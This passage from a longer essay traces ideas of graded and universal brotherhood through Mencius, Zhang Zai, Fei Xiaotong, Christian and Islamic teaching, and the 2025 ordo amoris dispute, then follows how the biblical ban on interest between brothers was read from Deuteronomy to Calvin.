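If the king extends his compassion by analogy, he should see that his people, like the ox, suffer without deserving it, and consistency then obliges him to spare them too. Singer's escalator of reasoning works in much the same way and has the same weakness, since the king can accept the comparison and feel nothing. Mencius also cannot be relying on consistency alone, because he excuses the king for being inconsistent about the sheep.

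*Analogical Reasoning*, a discussion on the same blog, suggests instead that Mencius may be using the ox only to show the king that he has the power of compassion, and then suggesting that he use it elsewhere. *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6* similarly treats the child at the well as evidence of an ability that people can exercise without first cultivating it. This reading fits the contrast between "not doing" and "not able" well, but it doesn't fit the sprouts as well, because they need the right conditions to grow. Van Norden lists these conditions as enough food and safety, moral education (including ritual practice), and personal effort. The later Confucian Zhu Xi (1130–1200) thought that extension means discovering one universal Pattern, or principle, in each new case. Some interpreters consider this metaphysics foreign to Mencius.

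The comparison probably only directs the king's attention to people he has been ignoring. His compassion then has to move him to act, so extension stalls when he looks away. Mencius remarks that a gentleman keeps away from the kitchen because he could not bear to eat an animal whose cries he had heard. This spares the gentleman's feelings but does nothing for the animal, and a king who stays away from hungry villages protects himself in the same way. Xuan also wanted to conquer the other states, and compassion for an ox was unlikely to outweigh that wish. He asked Mencius for instruction, but his army later invaded the state of Yan, apparently killing many noncombatants and taking plunder. Mencius resigned when it became clear that the king would not adopt his reforms. This is only one case, but extension failed with a man whom Mencius had judged capable of it.

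### Zhang Zai's family of heaven and earth

The Confucian Zhang Zai (1020–1077) took family language further than Mencius. In his short text the *Western Inscription*, he calls heaven his father and earth his mother, and writes, in Wing-tsit Chan's translation, "All people are my brothers and sisters, and all things are my companions." He describes the sick, the disabled and those without spouse or children as brothers in distress who have nobody to turn to.

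The family Zhang describes is ranked, with the emperor as the eldest son of heaven and earth and his ministers as the eldest son's stewards. The twelfth-century official Lin Li still thought this insulted the throne, because an ancient classic calls the ruler the people's father and mother, and calling him their brother demotes him. Zhang also praises Shensheng, a prince who accepted death when his father wrongly suspected him, as a model of how to submit to heaven and earth. He writes that these parents use poverty and sorrow to bring a person to completion. Zhang therefore uses the metaphor to urge people to accept their lot as well as to care for the weak.

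Yang Shi, a student of the philosopher Cheng Yi (1033–1107), feared that Zhang Zai's *Western Inscription* would lead readers to Mozi's impartial care. He wrote to Cheng that it described the substance of benevolence but not its function, meaning how to act on it. Cheng replied that the text shows that "principle is one but its applications are many", while Mozi's doctrine has two roots and no distinctions. He warned that people who see only the distinctions become selfish and lose benevolence, while those who see none love everybody alike, to the point of having no father, and lose righteousness. He also rejected the complaint about function, saying that Zhang wrote the text so that people would put it into practice.

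Yang changed his mind. He later explained that the one principle is the basis of benevolence and its many applications are the basis of righteousness, and he linked the many applications to Mencius's ranking of kin, people and things. He compared this to a body, which is a single thing even though nobody wears shoes on their head.

Cheng's reply removes part of the tension. Members of a family belong together but owe one another different things, so "we are all siblings" does not entail "we owe everyone the same". But the reply doesn't show that the *Inscription* contains the distinctions Cheng wants. Zhang distinguishes people by rank, age, virtue and need, and never says that a brother by blood should come before a brother by heaven and earth. If heaven and earth are everyone's parents, the stranger and the blood brother are equally their children. Cheng has to take the priority of close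 kin from Mencius, and Yang had reason to worry about readers who did not do the same.

Cheng's formula also permits unequal care without specifying how much of his grain a man should keep for his own children when a "brother in distress" is at the door. In conduct, he is close to the later Mohists, who also did more for those near them, but unlike them, he holds that the care itself should be unequal, as well as the help.

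Zhang tried to act on his concern for the poor. He planned to buy land with his students and divide it among farming families on an ancient model, but died before he could do so. His student Lü Dajun drew up a village compact in the 1070s whose members promised to help one another in fire, flood, illness and poverty. Neither scheme shows that the family language motivated them, since Confucians had other reasons for relieving poverty.

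### Fei Xiaotong's ripples

The sociologist Fei Xiaotong (1910–2005) described the same outward movement as a fact about society, but was much less hopeful about it. In *From the Soil*, essays he published in the late 1940s, he compared a Chinese person's relationships to the ripples from a stone thrown into water. The self is at the centre, as in Hierocles' circles, and ties weaken with distance. How far the ripples reach depends on the person's power. A rich household has a wide circle of relatives and dependants that shrinks when the money goes. By contrast, Fei compared Western groups, which he saw as having clear boundaries and equal members, to straws tied into bundles.

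Fei noted that Confucius, too, stressed extending outwards, or *tui* ("to push"), the word Mencius used with King Xuan. But ripples that start from the self can also contract. Fei thought that a person in such a society would sacrifice the state for his family and his family for himself, and that each sacrifice would look like loyalty to the smaller circle. Moral standards changed with the relationship, so a man who cursed corruption would hide his own father's, and might even ask him for some of the money. Mencius saw family feeling as the root of concern for others, but Fei thought it was a reason why that concern so often failed.

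Fei's critics have argued that he contrasted China and the West too neatly. Europeans have graded loyalties too, and the order of duties that Sidgwick reported from Victorian England would fit Fei's ripples well. China has long had groups with definite members, such as lineages and guilds, and the Mohists had organisations that could expel people. Fei also drew on village fieldwork and personal observation, and did not measure how much people cared about strangers. Chinese studies of identification with all humanity published in 2026 address that question more directly. The anthropologist Yan Yunxiang argued in 2006 that readers had taken the ripples to be only about closeness and had missed the hierarchy in Fei's account. For example, an uncle and a nephew are equally close to each other, but only the nephew owes obedience.

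## Brotherhood among believers and among all people in Christianity and Islam

The early Christian congregations were groups with definite members, like the bundles of straw in Fei Xiaotong's comparison. Anyone who joined became the "brother" or "sister" of every other member, whatever their nation or rank, and people who did not join remained outsiders. Muslims came to use these words in a similar way. But Christians and Muslims also believe that one God made every human being, which is a reason to call outsiders kin as well, and their teachers have disagreed about how far to take this idea.

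### How a convert became a brother

In the Hebrew Bible's laws on slavery and on lending at interest, "brother" means a fellow Israelite. Jesus separated the word from descent. When his mother and brothers came looking for him, he said that whoever did the will of God was his family (Mark 3:35). His followers took up this usage. Atkins (2022), in *What is a brother?*, counts more than fifty examples in the Acts of the Apostles and over 130 in the letters of Paul, the missionary who founded many of the first congregations outside Palestine. Paul explained that God adopts believers as his children through Christ, which makes them siblings.

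In his letter to Philemon, Paul calls a slave a brother. He wrote it from prison in the 50s or early 60s CE, after Philemon's slave Onesimus had come to him and converted. Readers have traditionally supposed that Onesimus had run away, though Paul never says so. Paul calls himself Onesimus's father, because he brought him to the faith, and sends him back "no longer as a slave but more than a slave, a beloved brother" (verse 16). He wants Philemon to regard Onesimus as a brother "both in the flesh and in the Lord" and to welcome him as he would welcome Paul. He also offers to pay whatever Onesimus owes.

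It is uncertain what Paul expected Philemon to do. "In the flesh" suggests that the new relation should govern everyday life as well as worship, and Paul says he is confident that Philemon will do more than he asks. Yet he never plainly asks Philemon to free Onesimus. The First Letter to Timothy, which most scholars attribute to a later writer using Paul's name, uses the same family word to support slavery. It tells slaves not to respect Christian masters less because they are brothers, but to serve them all the better (6:2). Becoming a master's brother therefore did not free a slave, and it could add to what the master expected of him.

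Elsewhere Paul asked for specific sacrifices in the name of brotherhood. Some Christians in Corinth were suing one another in the city's courts. In 1 Corinthians 6 he asks whether nobody in the congregation is wise enough to judge between one brother and another, and says they would do better to let themselves be cheated. He is shocked that they cheat their own brothers. Literal brothers also sued one another, and Atkins points out that those in the Bible rarely get on, from Cain and Abel to the pair who quarrel over an inheritance in Luke 12. Paul was holding the Corinthians to an ideal of brotherhood that many actual brothers did not meet.

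A believer could also lose his standing as a brother. In 1 Corinthians 5 Paul tells the congregation to expel a man who is living with his father's wife. They must not even eat with a "so-called brother" who is sexually immoral or greedy, worships idols, or is a drunkard or a swindler. Paul doesn't mean outsiders who do these things, because avoiding them would mean leaving the world, and he leaves their judgment to God. A Corinthian Christian could therefore eat with a neighbour who worshipped idols but not with a church member who did. This rule is harsher on brothers who do wrong than on strangers, the opposite of what the exclusion objection would lead us to expect.

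Paul urges the Galatians to work for the good of all, "and especially for those of the family of faith" (Galatians 6:10). The Greek word for the members of this family, *oikeioi*, shares a root with the Stoics' *oikeiōsis*. Paul's advice is a form of graded love in which shared faith rather than blood decides who comes first. Blood relatives kept their claims too, since 1 Timothy says that anyone who fails to provide for his own household is worse than an unbeliever.

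Paul acted on this kinship when he collected money from congregations in Greece and Macedonia for poor Christians in Jerusalem. Most of the donors were not Jews and would never meet the people they were helping, so the new brotherhood led them to give across national lines and long distances. The recipients were fellow believers, however, so the collection is not evidence of concern for strangers outside the faith.

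### "The least of these my brothers"

The best-known text for a wider brotherhood is Jesus's description of the last judgment in Matthew 25. A king gathers all the nations and separates those who fed the hungry, took in strangers and visited prisoners from those who did not. He tells the first group that whatever they did for "one of the least of these my brothers" they did for him. Readers have disagreed for centuries over whether these brothers are everyone in need or only Christians in need.

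The narrow reading rests on Matthew's vocabulary. Elsewhere in the gospel, when Jesus calls people his brothers in a religious sense, he means disciples. In chapter 10 he tells missionaries that whoever welcomes them welcomes him, and he promises a reward to anyone who gives a cup of water to "one of these little ones" because that person is a disciple. On this view, the king judges the nations by how they received poor and sometimes imprisoned Christian preachers.

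Supporters of the wide reading note that the people the king praises are surprised to learn that they were serving him, which is hard to explain if they had knowingly sheltered his messengers. Everyone on the list is in need, and nobody's beliefs are mentioned. When the king turns to those who failed, he says "the least of these" without "my brothers". In chapter 5, Jesus also tells his hearers to love their enemies, because God sends sun and rain on good and bad alike.

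Matthew's use of "brothers" probably favours the narrow reading, though the surprise is hard to reconcile with it. Either way, Christians had other reasons to help outsiders. Atkins thinks that Christians cared for the needy from the beginning without strict religious tests. She cites the *Didache*, one of the earliest summaries of Christian teaching, which repeats Jesus's instruction to give to anyone who asks. She also tells how Pachomius, a conscript soldier in Egypt who later founded monasteries, converted because local Christians were so generous to him.

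Some outsiders disliked the Christian practice of calling one another brothers. In the second century the Greek satirist Lucian mocked Christians for believing that they were all brothers, which made them easy prey for any swindler who joined them. The North African writer Tertullian, who defended the church around 200 CE, reported that pagans sneered at the name "brother". He answered that Christians were the pagans' brothers too, through their common mother, nature, although pagans were bad brothers. But he thought people who acknowledged one God as their father had a better right to the name.

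The emperor Julian, who ruled from 361 to 363 and tried to restore the worship of the old gods, is the most useful witness to Christian charity toward outsiders. In a letter to Arsacius, a pagan high priest in Asia Minor, he complains that the "impious Galileans" support "not only their own poor but ours as well", while pagans leave their own people without help. He orders hostels for travellers in every city and assigns grain and wine for strangers and beggars. His testimony is valuable because he had no wish to flatter Christians, though he may have exaggerated to shame his priests. The letter survives only in the work of a fifth-century church historian, and some modern scholars doubt that it is genuine. If it is, Christians were helping enough outsiders to embarrass their chief opponent. Julian also thought that this kindness to strangers had helped the church grow.

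### Brothers in faith and equals in creation

The Qur'an, which Muslims believe God revealed to Muhammad in the early seventh century, presents two ideas of human kinship a few lines apart. Verse 49:10 reads, "The believers are but brothers", and orders Muslims to make peace between them. This brotherhood includes a duty to intervene, since the preceding verse requires Muslims to reconcile two groups of believers at war and, if one side persists in aggression, to fight it until it stops.

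Quran 49:13 is addressed to all mankind. In it, God says that he created people from a male and a female and made them into nations and tribes so that they might know one another, and that the noblest among them is the most God-fearing. Muslims have often cited this verse against pride in ancestry or race. It gives everyone the same descent but does not use the word "brother". It teaches that birth does not make one person better than another, which is compatible with owing more to fellow believers.

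According to Islamic tradition, Muhammad tried early on to give the brotherhood of believers some of the legal force of family. He and his followers had lost most of their property when they left Mecca for Medina in 622. He paired the emigrants with Medinan Muslims as brothers, and for a time the partners inherited from each other. One Medinan, Sa'd ibn al-Rabi', is said to have offered half his wealth to his new brother, who declined with thanks and asked the way to the market. A later Qur'anic verse (8:75) returned inheritance to blood relatives. Muslims wrote these accounts down generations afterwards, so the details are uncertain. If the outline is right, the paired believers were still called brothers after they could no longer inherit from each other.

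Atkins writes that brotherhood in the Islamic world usually means brotherhood among Muslims, and much less often brotherhood among all people. Part of the difference from Christianity is that many Muslims hesitate to call God "Father", because the word seems to them to compromise his transcendence. They therefore cannot as easily argue that all people are siblings because they have one divine parent. Atkins adds that in Christian tradition, too, "brethren" has more often meant fellow Christians than fellow human beings.

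Islamic law also distinguished between believers and others in almsgiving. Most classical jurists reserved *zakat*, the obligatory alms, for Muslims, apart from a share for people whose goodwill the community hoped to win. They allowed Muslims to give voluntary charity to anyone, and the Qur'an permits kindness and justice towards unbelievers who have not fought against Muslims (60:8). This is close to Paul's rule of helping everyone but giving believers priority.

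A letter attributed to Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, instructs Malik al-Ashtar, whom he had appointed governor of Egypt. Ali ruled the Muslim empire from 656 to 661. The letter tells Malik to fill his heart with mercy for his subjects and not behave like a beast of prey, because each of them is either "your brother in religion or your equal in creation". It calls only fellow Muslims brothers, but it requires mercy towards non-Muslims too. It later tells Malik to give the poor a share of public funds, to which those who live furthest away have the same right as those nearby.

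The letter is well known from a collection that the scholar al-Sharif al-Radi compiled around 1010, about 350 years after Ali's death, and historians dispute whether Ali wrote it. Malik died on his way to Egypt, so he never applied it there. The argument is still a useful alternative to universal brotherhood, because it bases the protection of a Coptic Christian farmer on equality in creation and does not need to make him a brother. But the farmer remains a subject, and the letter does not cover anyone outside the governor's territory.

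### Freud's charge and Ratzinger's answer

Sigmund Freud thought that universal love had made Christians more hostile to outsiders. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), he asks why he should obey the commandment to love his neighbour as himself. His family and friends value his love as a sign that he prefers them, so he would wrong them by putting a stranger on the same level. If he must love the stranger merely as another inhabitant of the earth, like an insect or an earthworm, he expects the stranger to receive very little of his love. This repeats the dilution objection and adds the complaint that the people closest to us lose something they were entitled to.

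Freud's second argument concerns aggression, which he regarded as a basic human drive. He says a group can bind its members together in love as long as other people are left over to receive their aggression. He had noticed that neighbouring peoples who resemble each other closely, such as the Spanish and the Portuguese, are often the ones who mock each other. He concludes that once Paul had made universal love the foundation of his community, extreme intolerance towards outsiders was "the inevitable consequence". The Romans had not founded their state on love, and in his view religious intolerance was foreign to them.

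Christians persecuted Jews, pagans and heretics, and the sharp line between members and non-members made them easier to identify. But calling this persecution inevitable is too strong. Paul told the Corinthians to leave the judging of outsiders to God. Christians persecuted on a large scale only after the fourth century, when they controlled governments, so power explains at least part of the change. Roman tolerance also had limits, since officials executed Christians who refused to sacrifice to the gods, and Julian barred Christians from teaching classical literature.

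Freud's theory explains violence against people whom a brotherhood leaves out, so Augustine, the bishop of Hippo, is an awkward case for it. He insisted that the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa, were his brothers whether they liked it or not. He later defended using the state's power to force them back into the Catholic church, and he presented this coercion as an act of love. The Donatists suffered because Augustine counted them as family and would not let them leave.

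Joseph Ratzinger, the German theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI in 2005, defended a brotherhood with boundaries in *The Meaning of Christian Brotherhood* (1960). His argument can serve as a reply to Freud's charge, though he did not write it as one. He accepts that Christianity removes barriers of class and nation among its members but creates a new one between members and everyone else. He thinks this barrier is justified by what members do for outsiders. He distrusts a brotherhood that includes all people equally from the start, because it requires too little of anyone.

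Ratzinger draws this from pairs of brothers in Genesis, such as Isaac and Ishmael or Jacob and Esau, in which God chooses one and passes over the other. In his reading God chooses the one for the sake of the other, who remains a brother. In the same way, the church is a small group that exists for the many and serves them by preaching, by acts of love towards anyone in need, and by suffering on their behalf.

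Freud claims that a group needs outsiders to hate, and Ratzinger replies that a group can have outsiders and treat them as the people it is there to serve. Julian's letter, if genuine, describes Christians doing something like this. But Ratzinger's account is about what the church should be, and Christians who persecuted their neighbours belonged to the same church. His account also leaves Christians to decide what counts as serving outsiders, and Augustine thought he was serving the Donatists when he defended coercing them.

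### From believers to all humanity

In February 2019 Pope Francis and Ahmad al-Tayyeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Cairo, a leading institution of Sunni Islam, signed the *Document on Human Fraternity* in Abu Dhabi. They wrote that faith leads a believer to see a brother or sister in other people, and that God created all human beings equal and called them to live together as siblings. Their argument rests on creation, which both religions accept, and does not require calling God "Father". According to Atkins, the document's commitments include rejecting violence, especially in the name of religion, caring for the poor and recognising women's right to education.

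Atkins cautions that al-Tayyeb did not speak for the whole of Islam. Some Catholics objected that the document attributes the diversity of religions to God's will, which they thought put other faiths on a level with their own. The United Nations made the document's anniversary an International Day of Human Fraternity, and a mosque, a church and a synagogue opened on a shared site in Abu Dhabi in 2023. Neither development shows that Christians and Muslims have treated each other better since.

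Pope Francis developed the theme in *Fratelli tutti* (2020), an encyclical, or formal papal letter setting out church teaching. The title means "all brothers" and comes from St Francis of Assisi, the thirteenth-century founder of the Franciscan order. Atkins shows how far the pope had to extend the saint's meaning. St Francis was addressing his own friars, who had already joined a community with rules about how to live together. When he praised those who love a brother far away as much as one who is near, he meant that friars should not speak ill of absent friars. The pope applies the sentence to love that crosses geographical distance.

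Before the encyclical appeared, some Catholic women's groups complained that a title meaning "all brothers" left out women. The Vatican's editorial director, Andrea Tornielli, replied that the pope could not alter the words because they were a quotation, and that the letter was for both brothers and sisters. The letter does include women throughout, but the quotation is a weak defence of its title, because St Francis was speaking to an all-male community and the pope was otherwise willing to change the saint's meaning.

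Atkins asks what calling a stranger a brother adds, since Cicero already asked people to give strangers whatever help they could without loss to themselves. Part of her answer is that the metaphor draws on Christians' experience of living together. She describes a community of nuns in China who care, half in secret, for disabled children and get everything they need from members of the local church. She also points out that the Gospel of Luke often introduces a person in need simply as "someone" who turned up. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite (a temple assistant) pass by a wounded man, but a traveller from a despised people stops to help him, and the wounded man becomes a neighbour because the Samaritan stops.

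This makes the brotherhood depend on encounters, and any one person will meet very few of the world's people. Atkins follows the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur in saying that personal care also needs institutions, as the Samaritan needed an inn where he could leave the wounded man. Francis bases fraternity on something broader, arguing in the encyclical that without openness to "the Father of all" there are no solid and stable reasons for it. That gives believers a reason to include everyone, but people who do not believe in such a Father would need other reasons.

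### The 2025 dispute over the order of love

At the end of January 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, a convert to Catholicism, defended the Trump administration's immigration policy on Fox News. According to Contending Modernities' *On Political Boundaries and Christian Love*, he said that an American leader's compassion belongs first to fellow citizens, though this does not mean hating foreigners. He called it a "very Christian concept" that people love their family, then their neighbour, their community and their fellow citizens, and that "after that, you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world". When critics objected, he told them on X to "just google ordo amoris", Latin for "order of love" (Religion News Service, *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance’s definition of ‘ordo amoris’*, 2025).

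Augustine and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas understood the idea differently. Augustine wrote in *On Christian Doctrine* that we should love all people equally. Since nobody can help everyone, he advised giving special regard to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closest to us, and he compared their nearness to the result of drawing lots. He thus combined equal love with unequal help, much as the later Mohists did. Aquinas rejected this combination as unreasonable in the *Summa Theologiae* (part II-II, question 26). He held that charity puts God first, then oneself, then other people. Like Cheng Yi, he thought love itself should be unequal, so that we feel more intense affection for those closest to us as well as do more for them.

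Vance therefore had good authority for saying that Christians may love some people more than others. According to Fortune (2025), the Catholic League, an American advocacy group, said he was right about the hierarchy of Christian love. Eric Sammons, the editor of *Crisis Magazine*, said he was drawing on Augustine, Aquinas and the wider teaching of the church.

But Aquinas thought that the closest relation depends on the matter in hand, so relatives come first in family matters and fellow citizens in civic ones. Need can also change the order. Catholic World Report's *Pope Francis, Vance clash over 'ordo amoris'* (2025) quotes him as saying that in certain cases one should help "a stranger, in extreme necessity, rather than one's own father". Suppose a man has one loaf, his father has missed lunch and a stranger is starving. Aquinas would give the loaf to the stranger, unless the father were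 in comparable need. If Vance's "after that" means that people nearby must have all they need first, the father would get it. Vance may not have meant his sequence so strictly, but the dispute was largely about whether urgent need abroad could come before lesser needs at home.

His own list also supports his conclusion less well than it seems to. It puts neighbours and community before fellow citizens, so a migrant who has lived next door for ten years would come before a citizen in a distant state, unless "neighbour" covers only legal residents. The order of love is also mainly about whom to benefit first. It gives a father a reason to feed his own child before someone else's, but it doesn't settle what he may do to the other child. Deportation needs a separate justification, such as a state's right to control its borders.

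Francis answered in a letter to the American bishops dated 10 February 2025, without naming Vance. The Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops (2025) accepts that a nation may defend itself against violent criminals and regulate migration, but condemns mass deportation for damaging the dignity of people who fled poverty or persecution. Francis denies that Christian love is "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people, an image close to Hierocles' circles. He says people mature through relationships with everyone, especially the poorest. He writes that the true order of love comes from meditating on the Good Samaritan and on "the love that builds a fraternity open to all, without exception".

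Francis probably objected to starting with the self and treating everyone else as an optional extension. Rejecting all graded love would put him at odds with Aquinas, and nothing in the letter forbids parents from putting their children first. Father Raymond de Souza, a commentator cited by Catholic World Report, thought that Francis and Vance disagreed more about language than about theology. He suggested that Francis took up Vance's remarks to show solidarity with the American bishops, whom Vance had accused of running refugee programmes for the money.

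The parable of the Good Samaritan shows that a stranger can have a claim on us, but not what to do when that claim competes with a relative's, because the Samaritan had no relative who needed his help at the same time. Timothy O'Malley, a theologian at the University of Notre Dame, told Religion News Service that the neighbour is whoever comes to us face to face and needs help. On that account, migrants already living in the United States are among the neighbours of Americans. It is less clear what the parable requires us to do for people suffering far away, whom we never meet.

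Several theologians tried to include the needs of distant people in the order of love. Contending Modernities quotes the Aquinas scholar Stephen Pope, who grants that we cannot love every neighbour in the same way and to the same degree, but denies that this justifies caring only for one's own people. In a later article, *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, Pope (2026) gives high priority to the needs of the world's poorest people, at home and abroad, and asks each Christian to work out a responsible order based on their own life and capacities. This keeps special obligations but leaves much to individual judgment.

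Catholic Culture's *Vatican newspaper enters discussion of ordo amoris* (2026) reports that the Jesuit biblical scholar Jean-Pierre Sonnet moved further away from the idea of a ranking. He described the order of love as a "circulation between two poles", the near neighbour and the distant one, rather than a descending series of obligations. Plausibly, love learned at home can make people kinder to strangers, and helping strangers can improve life at home. But this image doesn't help someone with only one loaf of bread decide who should get it.

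The exchange had little visible effect on policy. Tom Homan, the Catholic official in charge of border enforcement, said that the pope should concentrate on the church and leave the border to the administration. At a Catholic prayer breakfast on 28 February, Vance said that bishops are "sometimes" right and "sometimes" wrong, and suggested that Catholics should neither ignore nor obsess over their clergy's views on public policy (Religion News Service, 2025). Francis had himself given practical help in 2016, when he brought twelve Syrian refugees from the Greek island of Lesbos to Rome on his plane, according to USCCB's *Pope to U.S.: Migration policies built on force, not truth*.

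### Leo XIV on fraternity

Francis died in April 2025. His successor, the American cardinal Robert Prevost, who took the name Leo XIV, had already taken part in the dispute. Grosso (2025) reports that on 3 February, a week before Francis's letter, Prevost's account on X shared a *National Catholic Reporter* column with its headline, "JD Vance is wrong: Jesus doesn't ask us to rank our love for others". According to NDTV, the Vatican later confirmed that the account was his. The headline goes further than Francis did, since Aquinas plainly ranks loves, but sharing an article is weak evidence that Prevost agreed with every word of it.

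As pope, Leo XIV has spoken about fraternity without returning to the question of rank. In *Audience with participants in the "World Meeting on Human Fraternity"*, Leo XIV (2025) told his visitors that spiritual traditions and critical thinking allow people to go beyond "blood or ethnic ties" and beyond kinships that accept only those who are similar. He began with Cain's murder of his brother Abel and took God's question to Cain, "Where is your brother?", as the measure of justice. This emphasizes duty, since the Bible's first brothers are a poor example of family affection. He added that the creation stories and genealogies give all peoples, even enemies, the same origin, and concluded that the earth's goods are for everyone.

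In October 2025, in the first major document of his papacy, Pope Leo moved from sibling metaphors to a parental one. WBHM's *Pope Leo says faith and love for migrants are connected* quotes his description of the church as a mother who accompanies people on the move: "Where the world sees threats, she sees children." The metaphor suggests that the church will protect migrants, but it also places them under a parent's authority, and many of them belong to other churches or religions.

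In his *Address of the Holy Father to the Participants in the 47th Meeting*, given to a large Catholic gathering in Rimini in August, Leo XIV (2026) said that persons come before borders and institutions. He urged young Catholics to reach out from their own groups to people of other cultures, especially the poorest. This is close to Ratzinger's case for a brotherhood that serves those outside it. Leo also said that there can be no enemies, and that even those who oppose us are brothers or sisters. Paul had reserved the name "brother" for people who shared his faith and kept its rules, but Leo extends it to opponents who have not joined or agreed to anything.

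## Lending at interest to brothers and strangers

The Hebrew Bible is more exact about lending to a brother than Leo XIV was about what people owe an opponent who is also their brother. Deuteronomy 23:19–20 forbids Israelites to charge a brother interest on money, food or anything else, but allows them to charge a foreigner. Jews and Christians argued for centuries about who counted as a brother, so the rule is a good test of what happens to a duty to kin when everyone becomes kin. Most writers in this dispute used "usury" for any charge on a loan, however small.

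### What the rule did for a borrower

Suppose an Israelite farmer loses part of his harvest and borrows six measures of wheat, and the lender wants seven back a year later. These figures come from the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin, whose commentary on the lending laws appears in CCEL's *Exodus 22:25*. In a normal year the farm yields one measure more than the family needs for food and seed. Without interest, the farmer clears the debt in six harvests. If the lender charges one measure in six every year, the farmer hands over his spare measure and still owes six. A farmer who can spare two measures a year clears an interest-free loan in three harvests, but with interest he needs five and pays about nine measures in all. Another bad year makes the debt grow, and he may lose his land or have to sell himself or his children.

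*Of biblical interest, brotherhood and charity* argues that the ban on interest was meant to limit creditors' power over debtors. It accepts that lenders who earned nothing would lend less, but holds that the ban made society less unequal and that this mattered more.

Israelites did not always keep the rule. Brett's historical review in *Usury* includes Nehemiah 5, which tells how poor Judeans in the fifth century BCE mortgaged their fields and gave up their children as slaves to other Judeans. Nehemiah accused the nobles of charging interest to their own brothers, and they promised to return the fields and the interest. If the story is accurate, the appeal to brotherhood worked, though Nehemiah was also the governor and made the nobles swear an oath.

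According to Psephizo's *Do we ignore biblical teaching on usury?*, Israelites had to treat a resident alien like a brother in lending. The foreigners in Deuteronomy were therefore people from outside the land, many of them probably traders. Jewish Virtual Library attributes the duty toward brothers to the covenant between God and Israel, which made its members brothers.

Interpreters still disagree about what the contrast between "brother" and "foreigner" means. *Lending and Interest in the OT* (Issler, 2016) sets out three readings. Two take the words to mark ethnic status, but one finds a total ban on usury behind the law and the other finds different rules for insiders and outsiders. The third takes the contrast to be economic. On this reading, a foreign merchant who borrows to buy stock is in a different position from a farmer who borrows to eat, so charging the merchant interest need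 not mean that foreigners matter less.

### Ambrose: interest as a weapon

Ambrose, bishop of Milan, wrote *On Tobit*, a treatise against moneylenders, between 376 and 390. Some lenders evidently defended themselves by citing the permission to charge foreigners. Ambrose answers that those foreigners were Israel's enemies, such as the Amalekites and Amorites. He argues that a person may take interest from someone he could lawfully kill, so the right to charge interest exists only where there is a right to wage war. He defines a brother as anyone who shares the lender's faith or lives under Roman law.

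This reading protects many more people than Deuteronomy does, since a pagan in Milan now counts as a brother, but it is much harsher towards those who remain outside. Deuteronomy lets an Israelite profit from a foreigner, while Ambrose treats the loan as a way of ruining him without a sword. Ambrose also thinks the Gospel goes further than the law, and a few pages later he tells Christians to lend even to enemies without expecting anything back. Still, the lawyer Gratian copied the remark about war into his collection of church law around 1140, and later lawyers discussed whether Christians could charge interest to Muslims.

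Ambrose also noticed that lenders hid the interest they took. Wealthy people who lent to merchants took no interest in coin, but asked the merchants for free wine and meat when they held a feast. He insisted that this was still interest.

The exclusion objection fits the medieval history of the rule well. Christians could not lawfully charge one another interest, but Jews, reading the same verse, could charge Christians. Christian rulers often barred Jews from other trades and then let the public blame them for lending. According to an encyclopaedia article hosted by CCEL, many of the complaints had no basis in fact, and the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and discussion, treated taking no interest from gentiles as an ideal.

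### Aquinas: a ban that covers everyone

In the *Summa Theologiae* (part II-II, question 78), Thomas Aquinas considers the objection that usury cannot always be a sin, because God's law forbids sin but lets the Israelites charge foreigners interest. He replies that the ban on charging fellow Jews shows that usury is wrong towards anyone, because "we ought to treat every man as our neighbor and brother", especially now that the Gospel calls everyone. He thinks God let the Israelites charge foreigners only to keep them from charging one another, which would have been worse.

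Aquinas treats everyone as a brother, which extends the duty not to charge interest to all humanity without weakening it. But his main argument against usury does not mention brothers. He compares money to wine, which people use by consuming it. A seller who charged once for the wine and again for drinking it would be selling the same thing twice, and a lender who wants his money back plus a fee for its use does the same. If that is right, interest wrongs a foreigner as much as a cousin. Aquinas needs universal brotherhood only to explain why the Bible's exception for foreigners no longer applies.

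The universal ban was hard to keep. *Usury Redux*, a summary of the historian John T. Noonan's work, says theologians let lenders ask for more than they had lent on two grounds, a loss the loan caused them or a profit they gave up by making it. Calvin later remarked that any lender could claim the second, since anyone with ready money can say he was about to buy something with it.

Lawyers and merchants also combined lawful contracts to produce the effect of a loan. In the "triple contract", a man puts 100 coins into a merchant's business as a partner and expects a profit of 12. In a second contract he gives up 4 of the expected 12 in return for the merchant's guarantee of his 100. In a third he gives up another 3 in return for a fixed payment of 5. He will now receive 105 whatever happens, just as if he had lent the money at 5 per cent. Jewish lenders and borrowers used partnership agreements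 for the same purpose.

### Calvin: a line between rich and poor

In November 1545 a banker named Claude de Sachin wrote to Calvin in Geneva, addressing him as a brother in the faith, and asked whether a Christian could charge moderate interest. In his reply, *Letter to Sachinus*, Calvin worried that a complete ban would bind people's consciences more tightly than God does, but that if he gave way at all, many would take more than he meant to allow. He wished usury would disappear from the earth, but since it would not, he asked how it could serve the public good.

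Calvin's argument has two main steps. First, the law of Moses was part of the Israelites' political constitution, so it binds other societies only as far as justice and kindness require. Second, the old complaint that money cannot breed money does not show that interest is wrong, because a house does not breed money either and nobody objects to rent. Calvin imagines a landowner, rich in farms but short of cash, who borrows from a less wealthy neighbour to buy another farm that will produce a crop every year. He sees no reason to condemn the lender for taking a share of that crop while approving of a landlord who charges a tenant a high rent.

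He then set seven limits, which Stückelberger (2009), in *No Interest from the Poor*, translates from a fuller version of the letter:

1. Lenders may not charge the poor, or anyone in great need or misfortune.
2. They may not care so much about profit that they neglect their duties or scorn a "poor brother".
3. The loan must pass Christ's test of treating others as one wants them to treat oneself.
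4. The borrower must gain at least as much from the money as the lender does.
5. Lenders must take their standard from the word of God, not from custom.
6. The loan must serve the public as well as the two parties.
7. Lenders may not charge more than local law allows, and must not assume that whatever it allows is fair.

Under the fourth limit, if a merchant borrows 100 coins at 5 per cent, the money must earn him at least 10, so that he keeps as much as he pays. Stückelberger reads the limit more loosely, as requiring only that the money earn enough to cover the interest. The loan of six measures of wheat to the farmer doesn't meet the limit on either reading, because he ate the wheat, but the first limit already protects him.

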